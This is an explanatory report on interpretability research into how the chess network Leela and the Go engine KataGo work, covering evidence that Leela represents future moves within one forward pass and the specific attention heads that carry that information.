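# Look-ahead and flawed concepts inside chess and Go networks: what the evidence shows

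## How chess and Go networks work, and how researchers look inside them

The strongest chess and Go engines, the computer programs that play these board games, contain neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose settings come from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. These engines beat every human in games without a handicap, but their results are little evidence of how they choose their moves. An engine can win nearly every game and still misjudge some feature of the game, as long as that feature seldom matters or no opponent knows how to exploit the mistake.

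Researchers have looked inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) and the Go engine KataGo, and tested them on positions that rarely arise in ordinary games, to find out whether their networks hold sound concepts. A sound concept here is an internal representation that correctly tracks a property of the game in rare positions as well as common ones, and that governs the network's play.

### The AlphaZero recipe

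Both engines use a method developed by the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess engine, and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied heavily on its network to evaluate each position.

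That network has two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head estimates who will win. Both come from a single forward pass, which runs the position through the network's layers from input to output without trying out moves on a board.

The engine tries out moves outside the network, using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, or tree search for short. Each step of the search starts from the current position and follows a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of each move that led there. The number of steps the engine takes to choose a move is called its number of visits. With one visit, the engine chooses its move using the network alone.

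Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule by which KataGo picks its way down the tree. At each position it follows the move with the highest total of

V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average value found so far below that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of visits that all moves from this position have received, and n is the number that this move has received. Suppose N is 100. A move with a probability of 20% and 4 visits gets a bonus of 1.1 × 0.2 × 10 / 5 = 0.44 on top of its value. By 19 visits the bonus would be down to 0.11, and the search turns elsewhere unless the move has proved good. A move with a probability of 0.1% has a bonus of only 0.011 before its first visit. The search can therefore neglect for a long time a move that the network has dismissed, and a blind spot in the network becomes, at least at low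 visit counts, a blind spot in the engine.

When the search ends, the engine normally plays the move with the most visits. In training it plays both sides of a great many games this way, and every position yields two lessons. The value head learns to predict how the game ended. The policy network learns to match the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Silver and colleagues put both into one quantity, which training pushes down:

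(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result, v is the predicted result, π represents the visit shares, and p represents the policy network's probabilities. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large.

The loop works because the search is stronger than the network that guides it. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains that the network learns to predict the moves of a stronger player, which is itself with look-ahead search added. The improved network then makes the search stronger again. Each search needs enough steps, because Wu found that a search with few steps seldom departs far from the policy network's own probabilities, which leaves the network little to learn. In its main training run, KataGo made a full search of 600 steps, later 1,000, on only a quarter of its turns, and it trained only on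 those turns.

So the policy network has to reproduce in one pass a result that took hundreds of steps of explicit look-ahead. It might do this with a large stock of heuristics based on the current position. It might also learn to do some of the looking ahead itself, by forming internal representations of specific later moves and using them to choose the present one. Training rewards a good match with the search regardless of how the network achieves it, so researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out which of the two happened.

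### Leela: one token for every square

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe Leela as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero's approach with several later enhancements. Leela has gone through many networks. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, picked the strongest one that was officially supported when they began. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network, so the three papers' findings are unusually easy to compare.

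Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A language model splits text into tokens, roughly word fragments, and passes information among them. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. For each square, the network receives a description of the piece on it, general facts such as castling rights, and a list of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move. It then represents each square with 768 numbers, called activations, which 15 successive layers revise.

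Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square takes from the other. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these weights, and all 360 heads have about 1.5 million. The network has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

At the end of the network, Leela gives each square one set of numbers for its role as a source (the square a piece leaves) and another for its role as a target (the square where it lands). It scores a move by multiplying the source numbers of the first square with the target numbers of the second, then drops illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Anything the network has computed about a move must therefore have reached that move's two squares by the last layer. Jenner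 and colleagues guessed that earlier layers similarly store information about future moves at those moves' squares, so they looked for it there.

This version of Leela learned from the search output of an earlier model rather than from games it produced itself, so it is literally a distillation of search into a network. The original network takes the last eight board positions as input, so anyone altering a position would also have to invent a history to match. Jenner and colleagues trained it a little further until it could work without the history, and the modified network was as strong as the original.

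### Chess puzzles

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no reply can stop. A puzzle is a position in which one move wins and every other move is clearly worse. Lichess, a free chess website, publishes a large collection of puzzles from human games, each with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. "Move" here means one turn by one player (chess players call this a half-move), so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

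In an example that Jenner and colleagues use throughout, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 with checkmate. The knight move gives up a piece, and only the checkmate justifies it. Such puzzles are good places to search for look-ahead, but a correct answer does not prove that the network looked ahead. A network that has seen thousands of similar attacks may recognise the pattern, as a strong human often does.

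### Groups, liberties and eyes in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and one in the corner has two. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White receives extra points, typically 7.5, to compensate for moving second.

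The opponent can never capture a group that has two eyes. An eye is an empty point or small empty area that the group encloses. The opponent cannot usefully play inside a one-point eye while the group has another liberty, because the invading stone would have no liberties. A second eye always provides that other liberty. A group without two eyes may still survive by winning a capturing race, in which two players each try to fill the liberties of the other's neighbouring group first. The outcome usually depends on how many liberties each group has.

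An eye is false when the stones around it are not securely connected, so the opponent can threaten part of the group and force its owner to fill the eye. Wu mentions a rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it. The rule is usually right, but it fails for cyclic groups, which form a large ring around other stones and are the groups that KataGo misjudges.

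### KataGo: local filters and extra outputs

The KataGo networks that showed this weakness are convolutional. A convolution computes new values for each point on the board from the old values at that point and its near neighbours, using the same small set of weights everywhere. Silver and colleagues thought such networks suited Go well because its rules are the same across the board and liberties depend on adjacent points. Convolutional networks suit chess less well because a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

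Convolutions spread information slowly across the board. Apart from a wider first layer, KataGo's convolutions mostly cover a 3-by-3 patch, so information advances one point per layer. A signal needs about 17 successive convolutions to cross a full-size board from edge to edge. To speed this up, Wu added global pooling, which computes averages and maxima over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. In two-day test runs, a version with most of this pooling removed needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach a given strength. However, pooling only summarizes the board and does not trace a path from one stone to the next.

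KataGo also differs from AlphaZero in that it receives some Go knowledge from the start. Its input marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, but the network must work out higher counts itself. Besides the policy and value, it predicts the opponent's next move, the final score, and the eventual owner of every point on the board. Wu added these outputs to give the network better feedback. If a player loses because of one misjudged corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but a wrong ownership prediction does. Removing the ownership and score outputs slowed training about as much as removing the pooling. The ownership map also shows observers which groups the network predicts will live.

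KataGo's newest networks use a different architecture, the transformer. KataGo's official training site announced the first release with transformer support on 29 July 2026, and on 25 August it began moving self-play to the new networks.

### What "superhuman" means

An engine is superhuman if it reliably beats the best human players in even games. The evidence for this is usually its rating. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to roughly ten wins for every loss, but ratings can be compared only within the same pool of players. A rating also applies only to a network run with a particular number of visits.

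The full chess engines play well above human level. The release notes for Stockfish 18 describe it as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and Leela with its tree search competes with Stockfish to be the strongest engine.

Nobody has shown that Leela's network is superhuman without search. Jenner and colleagues cite a Lichess bot that played from a slightly smaller Leela network, without search, and reached ratings above 2600, which they place clearly below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues measured the studied network itself at 2268 in their own tournament and at 2099 to 2306 on Lichess, depending on the time control. The studied network should be the stronger of the two, and its lower ratings are probably due in part to the test conditions, since the bots chose their first few moves partly at random. The discrepancy is a reason not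 to read much into any one of these ratings. The network alone is still a very strong player, and the tree search may or may not correct its flaws.

Researchers have estimated KataGo's strength with different amounts of search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that the strongest network then available, playing without search, would rate about 2738 on the goratings.org scale. They equate this with a weak professional, though elsewhere in the paper they call the network competitive with top professionals. With 8 visits its rating rises to about 3063, within the world's top 500. Beyond 128 visits it is superhuman, and at 512 its rating is near 4500, more than 600 points above the best human of the day. A newer network, from December 2023, needs less search. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) estimates its rating at 3951 with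 64 visits.

These figures come from a chain of comparisons between programs. The chain ends with ELF OpenGo, an older engine that won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Their own main result, a weak program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, violates this assumption. The ratings are still a fair guide to how KataGo fares against people who play normal Go.

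Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2-1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game. He won the second by 4.5 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and the third by 11.5, according to The Korea Times.

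Both of Shin's winning margins were smaller than his head start. By a simple count, KataGo made up 13.5 points in one game and 6.5 in the other, and would have won both from an even start. The count is crude, because a player who is ahead will give up points for safety, and Shin had announced that he would do so. But Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin himself chose a two-stone handicap because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". After the match he would not say that he could win consistently even with the handicap. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, so the result does suggest that the gap is smaller than they supposed.

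### Probes, patching and ablation

A network's activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers. To find out what they contain, researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the activations, such as the square where the third move of a puzzle will land. If the probe succeeds on positions it was not trained on, either the activations contain that information or the probe computes the answer itself. Jenner and colleagues checked for the second possibility by training the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters. If the probe scores high on the real network and low on the random copy, then Leela's training put the information there.

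A probe's success does not mean that Leela uses the information, since a network can carry information that no later layer uses. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a property may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information stored at a particular place inside it. Researchers run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version in which the winning move no longer works. They then rerun the original puzzle, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered version and let the rest of the computation proceed normally. If the probability of the winning move drops sharply, the output depended on something stored at that square in that layer.

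Patching can only expose information that differs between the two positions, so its results depend on how the position is altered. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidate alterations for a typical puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely affected the output of a far weaker network with 390,000 parameters. This selected changes whose importance only the stronger network detects. Patching shows where necessary information is located, but not what that information is. A large effect at h4 does not prove that the network stores "rook to h4" there. Researchers also need a probe to show that.

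The Leela studies measure these effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the move. In one patching experiment the average drop was 1.88. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0. Subtracting 1.88 gives odds of e^(−1.88), or about 0.15, and a probability of 0.15/1.15, or about 13%. The same drop would lower a 90% probability to 58%, so an average drop in log odds does not correspond to a fixed drop in probability.

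Ablation is a blunter method, in which researchers set a chosen quantity to zero and see what the network loses. It can target one connection among more than a million. Jenner and colleagues used it this way on L12H12, an attention head that often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. If the quantity never takes that value in normal operation, the damage may reflect general disruption rather than the loss of anything specific. Researchers therefore need comparisons, such as zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once. When an ablation does no harm, the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

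All of this evidence is about the positions that researchers feed into the networks. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because the right line of play is hard to look for inside a network that may be following a wrong one. This was a sensible way to test whether look-ahead exists at all, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism operates or whether it decides the move when other influences favor a different one.

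## Leela represents the move after next

Jenner and colleagues found evidence that Leela's network looks ahead within a single forward pass in a selected class of difficult puzzles. Later studies of Leela have reused their code and methods, so any weakness in this first study would carry over to the others.

In their running example, White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black's king is in the corner on h8, and White's queen guards g8, the king's escape square. Black's h7 pawn captures the knight, which opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate. Leela chooses the knight move, and the researchers asked whether anything about a rook on h4 influenced that choice.

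### Selecting puzzles and altered positions

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions run to at least three moves, and kept about 22,500 (2.5%). They kept a puzzle only if Leela's network gave a probability of at least 50% to every move the solver makes. They also discarded any puzzle where Little Demon 2, a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% to any of those moves, because simple heuristics might be enough to solve it.

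The opponent's reply in the principal variation also had to be easy to predict, so the weak network had to give it a probability of at least 50%. If Black had two good answers to the knight move, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and the researchers would not know which future move to look for inside the network.

The networks process each position separately. The filter uses Leela's probability for the rook move in the position after the pawn has captured, when checkmate is one move away. Finding the rook move at that point does not show that Leela had already represented it two turns earlier. The condition only ensures that Leela can play the whole line.

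Lichess bases its difficulty ratings on people's attempts at the puzzles, but the researchers preferred to measure difficulty for a neural network. They set their thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and judging whether they seemed interesting, and they did not adjust the thresholds after seeing the results. This matters because only 2.5% of the puzzles remained after filtering, and choosing thresholds to fit the results could have produced the reported effects.

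The weak network also helped choose the altered positions for activation patching. The researchers discarded any change that lowered the network's log odds for the correct move by more than 0.2. Such changes tend to spoil the move for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece lands. They also discarded changes that made the position clearly better for the solver, because these often create another very strong move, for instance by leaving the opponent's queen where the solver can take it. Of the remaining changes, they used the one that least affected the weak network's move probabilities.

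In the example, the altered square is h6. A piece there blocks the final check from a rook on h4 to the king on h8, so White has given up a knight for nothing. If a network evaluated the knight move only as a check next to an exposed king, its output would probably change little when h6 was altered. Leela's output does change, and patching can show where in the network the difference matters.

### Patching the square of the third move

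The researchers patched one square in one layer at a time. In this example, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, because h6 is the only square where the two inputs differ. Overwriting it at the start amounts to giving Leela the altered puzzle. In the last layers, patching g6 has the largest effect, because the network computes the score of the knight's move from the squares where the knight starts and lands.

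The square h4 becomes important in the middle layers, although nothing in the design requires it to. The input at h4 is the same in both versions, and the score of the knight move does not draw on h4 directly. So if overwriting h4 in a middle layer lowers that score, earlier layers must have computed something at h4 that differs between the versions, and later layers must have used it.

The same pattern appears in the averages over all the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88. For comparison, the researchers excluded that square, the landing square of the first move and the altered square, then found which of the other 61 squares lowered the log odds most in each puzzle. These largest effects average 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to only 37%.

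This comparison is demanding because the researchers could pick the strongest of the 61 other squares separately in each puzzle, after seeing the effects, while the principal variation fixes the third move's landing square in advance. It also tests another explanation for the result. Squares near a threatened king may matter in any attack, and h4 might matter only because it is on an open file in front of one. If so, another square of that kind should often matter as much, but on average none does.

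Most of the information seems to be on the squares where pieces land rather than the squares where they start, for both the first and third moves. The researchers do not know why.

### One attention weight in L12H12

The information Leela stores at h4 has to reach the knight's squares before the network scores the knight's move. To find how it gets there, the researchers patched the output of each attention head in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

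One of the head's 4,096 attention weights sets how much information moves from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. In the example, that is from h4 to g6. This weight is the largest in the head in 29.8% of the puzzles.

The researchers set this single weight to zero and left the rest of the network alone. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect, so general disruption can hardly explain the result.

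Jenner and colleagues describe the head L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one, although this all happens in one pass through the network. The head's position fits the patching results, in which the landing square of the third move matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the landing square of the first move matters most after layer 12. L12H12 appears to help cause this shift.

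This weight can't be the only mechanism involved. If more than 10% of puzzles show a drop above 1.5, most of the remaining puzzles show a smaller one, and in those Leela can do without the weight. It may get the same information to the first move's square by another route, or it may not need the information. The researchers say other heads might do similar work.

The version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference adds a test that the June 2024 preprint lacks. The policy and value heads share almost the whole network, so look-ahead used for one should show up in the other. The researchers repeated the patching and ablation experiments, but measured Leela's estimated probability of winning instead of the probability it gave the correct move. The results were broadly the same. Ablating L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49, about as much as it had lowered the log odds of the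 correct move. Another attention head, L14H3, was very important to the value estimate but not to the choice of move.

This extra test is useful because a sacrifice is good only if the follow-up works. A network could learn to favor knight moves to g6 in certain attacks without its estimate of the winner depending on where the rook goes next. In Leela, both the choice of move and the estimate of the winner depend on the information at the third move's square.

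### Heads that follow the movement of the pieces

L12H12 carries information from the rook's square to the knight's. That information is useful only if the network can also compute what a rook on h4 would achieve. Jenner and colleagues think Leela does this with what they call piece-movement heads.

These are attention heads whose weights resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. In a knight head, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away. The researchers inspected the attention patterns by hand and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They found weaker signs of heads for the other pieces and left those out. Kings rarely make the first move in their puzzles, and different heads seem to handle pawn moves and pawn captures. Queens have at most a handful of heads, probably because a queen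 moves like a rook and a bishop combined.

The obvious use for such heads is to work out what pieces can do from their current squares. The researchers suspected that Leela also uses them to work out what a piece could do from a square it has not reached yet, and tested this with an ablation. They zeroed the weights that carry information out of the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that makes that move. In the example, they cut every rook head's connections out of h4 except the one back to d4, where the rook starts. Leela could still compute that the rook can go to h4, but the rook heads could not carry the consequences of its being there, such as the check on the king.

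The example ends with the rook move, so it only illustrates the method. For the measurement, the researchers used puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, which left something to work out after the third. In 60% of these puzzles, the ablation lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Cutting the same square's connections in the heads for other piece types had little effect, as did cutting a random square's connections in the heads for the relevant piece type.

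The 60% and the 10% for L12H12 come from interventions that aren't comparable. The L12H12 experiment removes one number, while this one removes 63 weights in each of at least 22 heads, well over a thousand in total, and uses a different set of puzzles. The controls support the argument more than the size of the effect does. The damage depends on cutting both the right square and the right type of piece, and only the future move links the two. If h4 mattered only because it was a busy square, the bishop heads there should matter too.

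Some ambiguity remains because the same heads also do work other than look-ahead. A rook head that connects h4 to the rest of the file, for example, may help Leela judge the present position as well as the future one. Jenner and colleagues say that the heads probably serve many simpler functions, and that many of those involved in look-ahead probably do not specialize in one piece.

### Reading the third move with a probe

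To test whether the information at the third move's square identifies the third move, the researchers trained a probe, which they modeled on the arithmetic that L12H12 uses to compute its weights. The probe starts from the landing square of the first move, which they can read off Leela's output. It then gives every square y on the board a probability of being the landing square of the third move:

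P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c ]

Here t₁ and t₃ are the landing squares of the first and third moves. h_y is the set of 768 activations on square y after a given layer, and h_t₁ is the same for the first move's landing square. The probe learns the matrices U and V and the constant c in training. Each matrix turns 768 activations into 32 numbers. The dot means multiplying the two sets of 32 numbers pair by pair and adding up the products, which gives one score for each square. Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

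The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two squares' activations separately. It can check whether the activations match in some learned way, but it has no layers that could work out a checkmate. In the example, it compares the activations on g6 with those on each square of the board, and it succeeds if h4 gets the highest score. A second bilinear probe, with its own matrices, compares h4 with each square to find the one the piece comes from, here d4.

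The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. The probes' accuracy at predicting the third move's landing square mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random parameters, the same kind of probe reaches 15%. Guessing at random among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even the random copy provides some useful information, presumably because it still contains the board position in scrambled form. The difference between 15% and 92% is due to what Leela has learned. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same filter again, obtained 23,601 solved puzzles, and report an accuracy of 90%.

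The probe can reach 92% accuracy only because the filter leaves puzzles with one clear line of play. In an ordinary position, the move after next depends on the opponent's reply, so no probe could predict it as well. The result therefore shows that a probe can identify the third move from Leela's activations when the position has a definite third move.

The probe provides the most direct evidence about future moves but the least information about how Leela chooses a move. In a December 2024 podcast interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said he would be wary of any claim about mechanism that rested on the probe alone. He said the interventions show cause and effect, but it takes some interpretation to see them as evidence about look-ahead.

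A more direct experiment would combine the two by using the probe to find the part of the activations that encodes "rook to h4", removing it or replacing it with another move, and checking whether Leela changes its first move accordingly. Jenner said that subtracting the direction found by the probe often harms Leela's play, but that arbitrary changes to the activations do about as much harm. He had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different move. The evidence that Leela uses the information the probe finds therefore remains indirect. The probe finds the third move at the square and around the layers where patching has its unusual effect, and it uses the same kind of comparison as a head that has been shown to affect Leela's choice of move.

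### How well the evidence supports look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They chose positions where they expected to find look-ahead, and note that even people judge many positions without calculating. They called their findings an "existence proof" in the preprint but changed this to "clear evidence" in the conference version. The second description is better because each experiment leaves some room for other explanations.

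The weak network makes an explanation based on heuristics less plausible but doesn't rule it out. A network with 109 million parameters can store far more specific patterns than one with 390,000, so its heuristics may still solve puzzles that the weak network can't. Leela could have learned, for example, that the knight move works when the queen guards g8, a rook can reach the h-file and nothing can block it. Such a pattern also depends on the state of h4 and h6, so patching those squares would disturb it too. This is the core of the objection by p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which is part of a wider dispute over whether Leela searches. The evidence from the piece-movement heads is the hardest to explain as a collection of separate patterns, because the same ablation rule, applied to whichever piece makes the third move, hurts Leela's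 performance in a wide range of puzzles.

Keeping only the puzzles that Leela solves also limits the result. The preprint argued that there was no reason to expect Leela to represent the best line in a puzzle it gets wrong. The conference version says only that researchers would not know which line to look for. The more cautious wording has held up better, because Sandmann and colleagues later found representations of the right line in thousands of puzzles where Leela plays the wrong move.

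Jenner told Filan that even some of the selected puzzles show no effect. He and his colleagues looked through a number of these and could usually find a reason, but he conceded that this should perhaps not convince a reader. When there is an effect, he said, it is often large, and a very small intervention can lower a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%. He guesses that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that in many positions heuristics already give the right move, so removing the look-ahead changes nothing. This would explain the uneven effects, but none of the experiments tests it.

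The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. The weak network apparently fails more often on sacrifices, so removing the puzzles it can solve leaves mostly sacrifices.

This matters because the effects are generally much stronger in those puzzles. Jenner and colleagues divided the set and repeated every experiment on both parts. When the first two moves land on different squares, most of the effects are smaller but follow the same pattern. For head L12H12, however, the main result reverses, and zeroing the weight between the third and first moves' squares does less damage than zeroing the other 4,095 weights. The researchers suggest that the head may have a different, less important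 function in these puzzles.

Diogo Cruz divided the puzzles more finely in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Among puzzles exactly three moves long, patching L12H12 has its largest effect, an average drop of 0.73 in log odds, when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When the first two moves land on different squares and the third does not return to the first move's square, no single head has a strong effect. The weight from the third move's square to the first move's square also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate than in other puzzles.

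So the running example, a sacrifice that leads to mate, is close to the ideal case for L12H12. The head is better described as a component for one common kind of combination than as Leela's general channel for information about future moves. The evidence that Leela represents the third move depends less on this kind of combination, since the patching and probing results are broadly similar in both parts of the set.

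The opponent's reply is harder to find in the network, although a person working through the example thinks of all three moves in order, with the pawn capture opening the file for the rook. Patching the landing square of the reply has no comparable effect, even when that square differs from the first move's. Jenner and colleagues also checked whether L12H12 might carry information from the third move to the second, and found an even smaller effect than from the third to the first. Cruz found no type of puzzle in which a separate second move has a significant direct role.

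Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Their filter keeps only puzzles with a predictable reply, so Leela may not need to store much about it. The measurement may also miss stored information about the reply, because patching registers an effect only if the correct first move becomes less likely. Removing information about Black's best answer to the knight move should not lower Leela's rating of that move, and might even raise it. Cruz's probes can find the square of the reply in the activations, which supports the idea that the information is present but does not show that Leela uses it. The experiments thus establish a dependence on the solver's own next move, but they do not show that Leela plays out the sequence turn by turn.

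Jenner and colleagues say first among the limitations of their work that they have not found the algorithm Leela uses. They identified some of the places where Leela keeps information about future moves and some of the attention heads that carry it, but not the rule by which the network finds the rook move in the first place. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) have since taken a step toward finding the algorithm in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They replace Leela's attention heads and the other main component of its layers with approximations in which only a few parts are active at a time, which makes individual pathways easier to follow. In a detailed case study, they traced pathways that correspond to recognizable tactical considerations. They also report signs that Leela processes several considerations in parallel.

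In his interview with Filan, Jenner described two procedures that would fit his results equally well. Leela might start from an attractive later move, such as the rook's checkmate, and favor a first move that prepares it. Or it might work out a good follow-up to each of several first moves and compare the moves on that basis. Both count as look-ahead, but only the second would be a search. To tell them apart, researchers need positions with more than one promising line, and the puzzle filter was designed to exclude those positions.

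## How far ahead Leela looks, and whether it searches

In the first study of look-ahead in Leela, Jenner and colleagues looked no further than the solver's second turn and used only puzzles with one clear line of play. They list as a limitation that they did not test whether Leela compares different lines, which one might call search. Later work has examined more distant moves and positions with two promising lines.

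There are three rival accounts of how the network chooses a move. It may have learned a very large number of patterns, some covering several moves, so that recognizing one includes checking that a piece can reach a certain square later. It may look ahead along one promising line and use the result to choose its first move. Or it may search, which means working out several lines and choosing the move whose line ends best. These accounts overlap, because a pattern that covers three moves holds much the same information as a look-ahead of three moves. They differ in how well the network should handle positions unlike its training games, and in what should happen when someone alters its internal representation of a future move.

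### Sorting puzzles by where the pieces land

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares its moves land on. Each digit stands for one move, and each new square gets the next unused number. In the knight sacrifice on g6, the knight lands on g6, the pawn captures on g6 and the rook lands on h4, so the label is 112. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. In a 122 puzzle, the solver's second move captures the piece the opponent just moved. A label of 11223 usually means two sacrifices in a row on different squares, then a move to a third square.

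The labels leave out the squares where pieces start. Cruz also divided the 112 puzzles by starting squares, and the patching results hardly changed.

Averaging over all puzzles hides most of the differences these labels reveal. L12H12 matters mainly in puzzles labelled 112, so on average it looks moderately useful, although that is true of few individual puzzles. Even the earlier division into two groups mixed puzzles of different lengths. It put 11234 puzzles with 112 puzzles, although in an 11234 puzzle the fifth move may justify the first.

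### The fifth and seventh moves

If each player's turn counts as one move, the fifth move is the solver's third turn and the seventh is the solver's fourth. Chess players would therefore call a mate on the seventh move "mate in four."

For most types of five-move puzzle, patching the landing square of the fifth move makes the correct first move less likely. The effect is strong in 11223 puzzles, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. Cruz found the same order among three-move puzzles, where patching the third move's square has the largest effect in 112, a smaller one in 123 and the smallest in 122. The effect seems to depend on how the future move relates to the two moves just before it. It is large when the opponent has just landed on the square the solver last moved to and the solver now moves elsewhere, and small when the solver is recapturing.

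L12H12 follows roughly the same rule. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. In 11234 puzzles, the link from the fifth to the first is weaker. Leela therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances, which is harder to explain if it has memorized each combination separately. However, puzzle types 12334 and 12344 do not fit the rule, and Cruz proposed it after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new puzzles.

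This head acts only once in each forward pass, so it cannot carry information from the fifth move to the third and then carry the result to the first. Any such chain would have to use other heads.

The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Cruz collected about 2,200 seven-move puzzles with looser filters than before. The weak comparison network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and Cruz set no condition on how obvious the opponent's reply was. Leela had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but not to the fifth or seventh, so some puzzles may end in moves that Leela would not find.

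In type 1123456, a probe is less accurate for each later move by the solver, and for the seventh move it is only slightly more accurate than a probe on a network with random parameters. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect in most types, and in three types L12H12 also carries a little information from that square to the first move's square. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The evidence is good only as far as the fifth move, although the paper's summary says that Leela can process information "up to seven moves ahead".

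It is unclear how Leela represents the opponent's moves. Patching finds no direct role for a separate fourth move, just as it found none for the second. Probes can identify the fourth move's square, but less accurately than the fifth's. If Leela worked through a line move by move, it would need the fourth move before it could find the fifth, so the fourth ought to be at least as easy to read. Perhaps the network stores the opponent's replies in a form that these probes read badly. It may also find a strong later move without working out every move in between.

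### L12H12 before mate, L12H17 otherwise

In longer puzzles, another head in the same layer, L12H17, also carries information from the third move's square to the first's. It has little effect in puzzles that are only three moves long. It matters most when the line begins with a recapture and the fourth and fifth moves land on different squares, especially if the fifth returns to the square of the first. In those puzzles, Leela relies on L12H17 more than on L12H12.

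Cruz then compared puzzles that end in checkmate with those that don't, keeping the pattern of landing squares the same. L12H12 contributes more in the mating puzzles, and L12H17 contributes more in the others, where the solver typically wins material. Because the pattern is held constant, this difference can't simply reflect different landing squares in mating attacks. The division is only a tendency, and both heads are active in some types of puzzle. A third head, L13H3, makes a smaller contribution in puzzles where two consecutive moves later in the line share a square.

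This specialization fits none of the three accounts perfectly. A general search procedure would not obviously need separate routes for mates and for winning a piece. But each head works across many positions and pieces, which is more general than a list of memorized combinations. Cruz says the study cannot settle whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

### Two promising lines in one position

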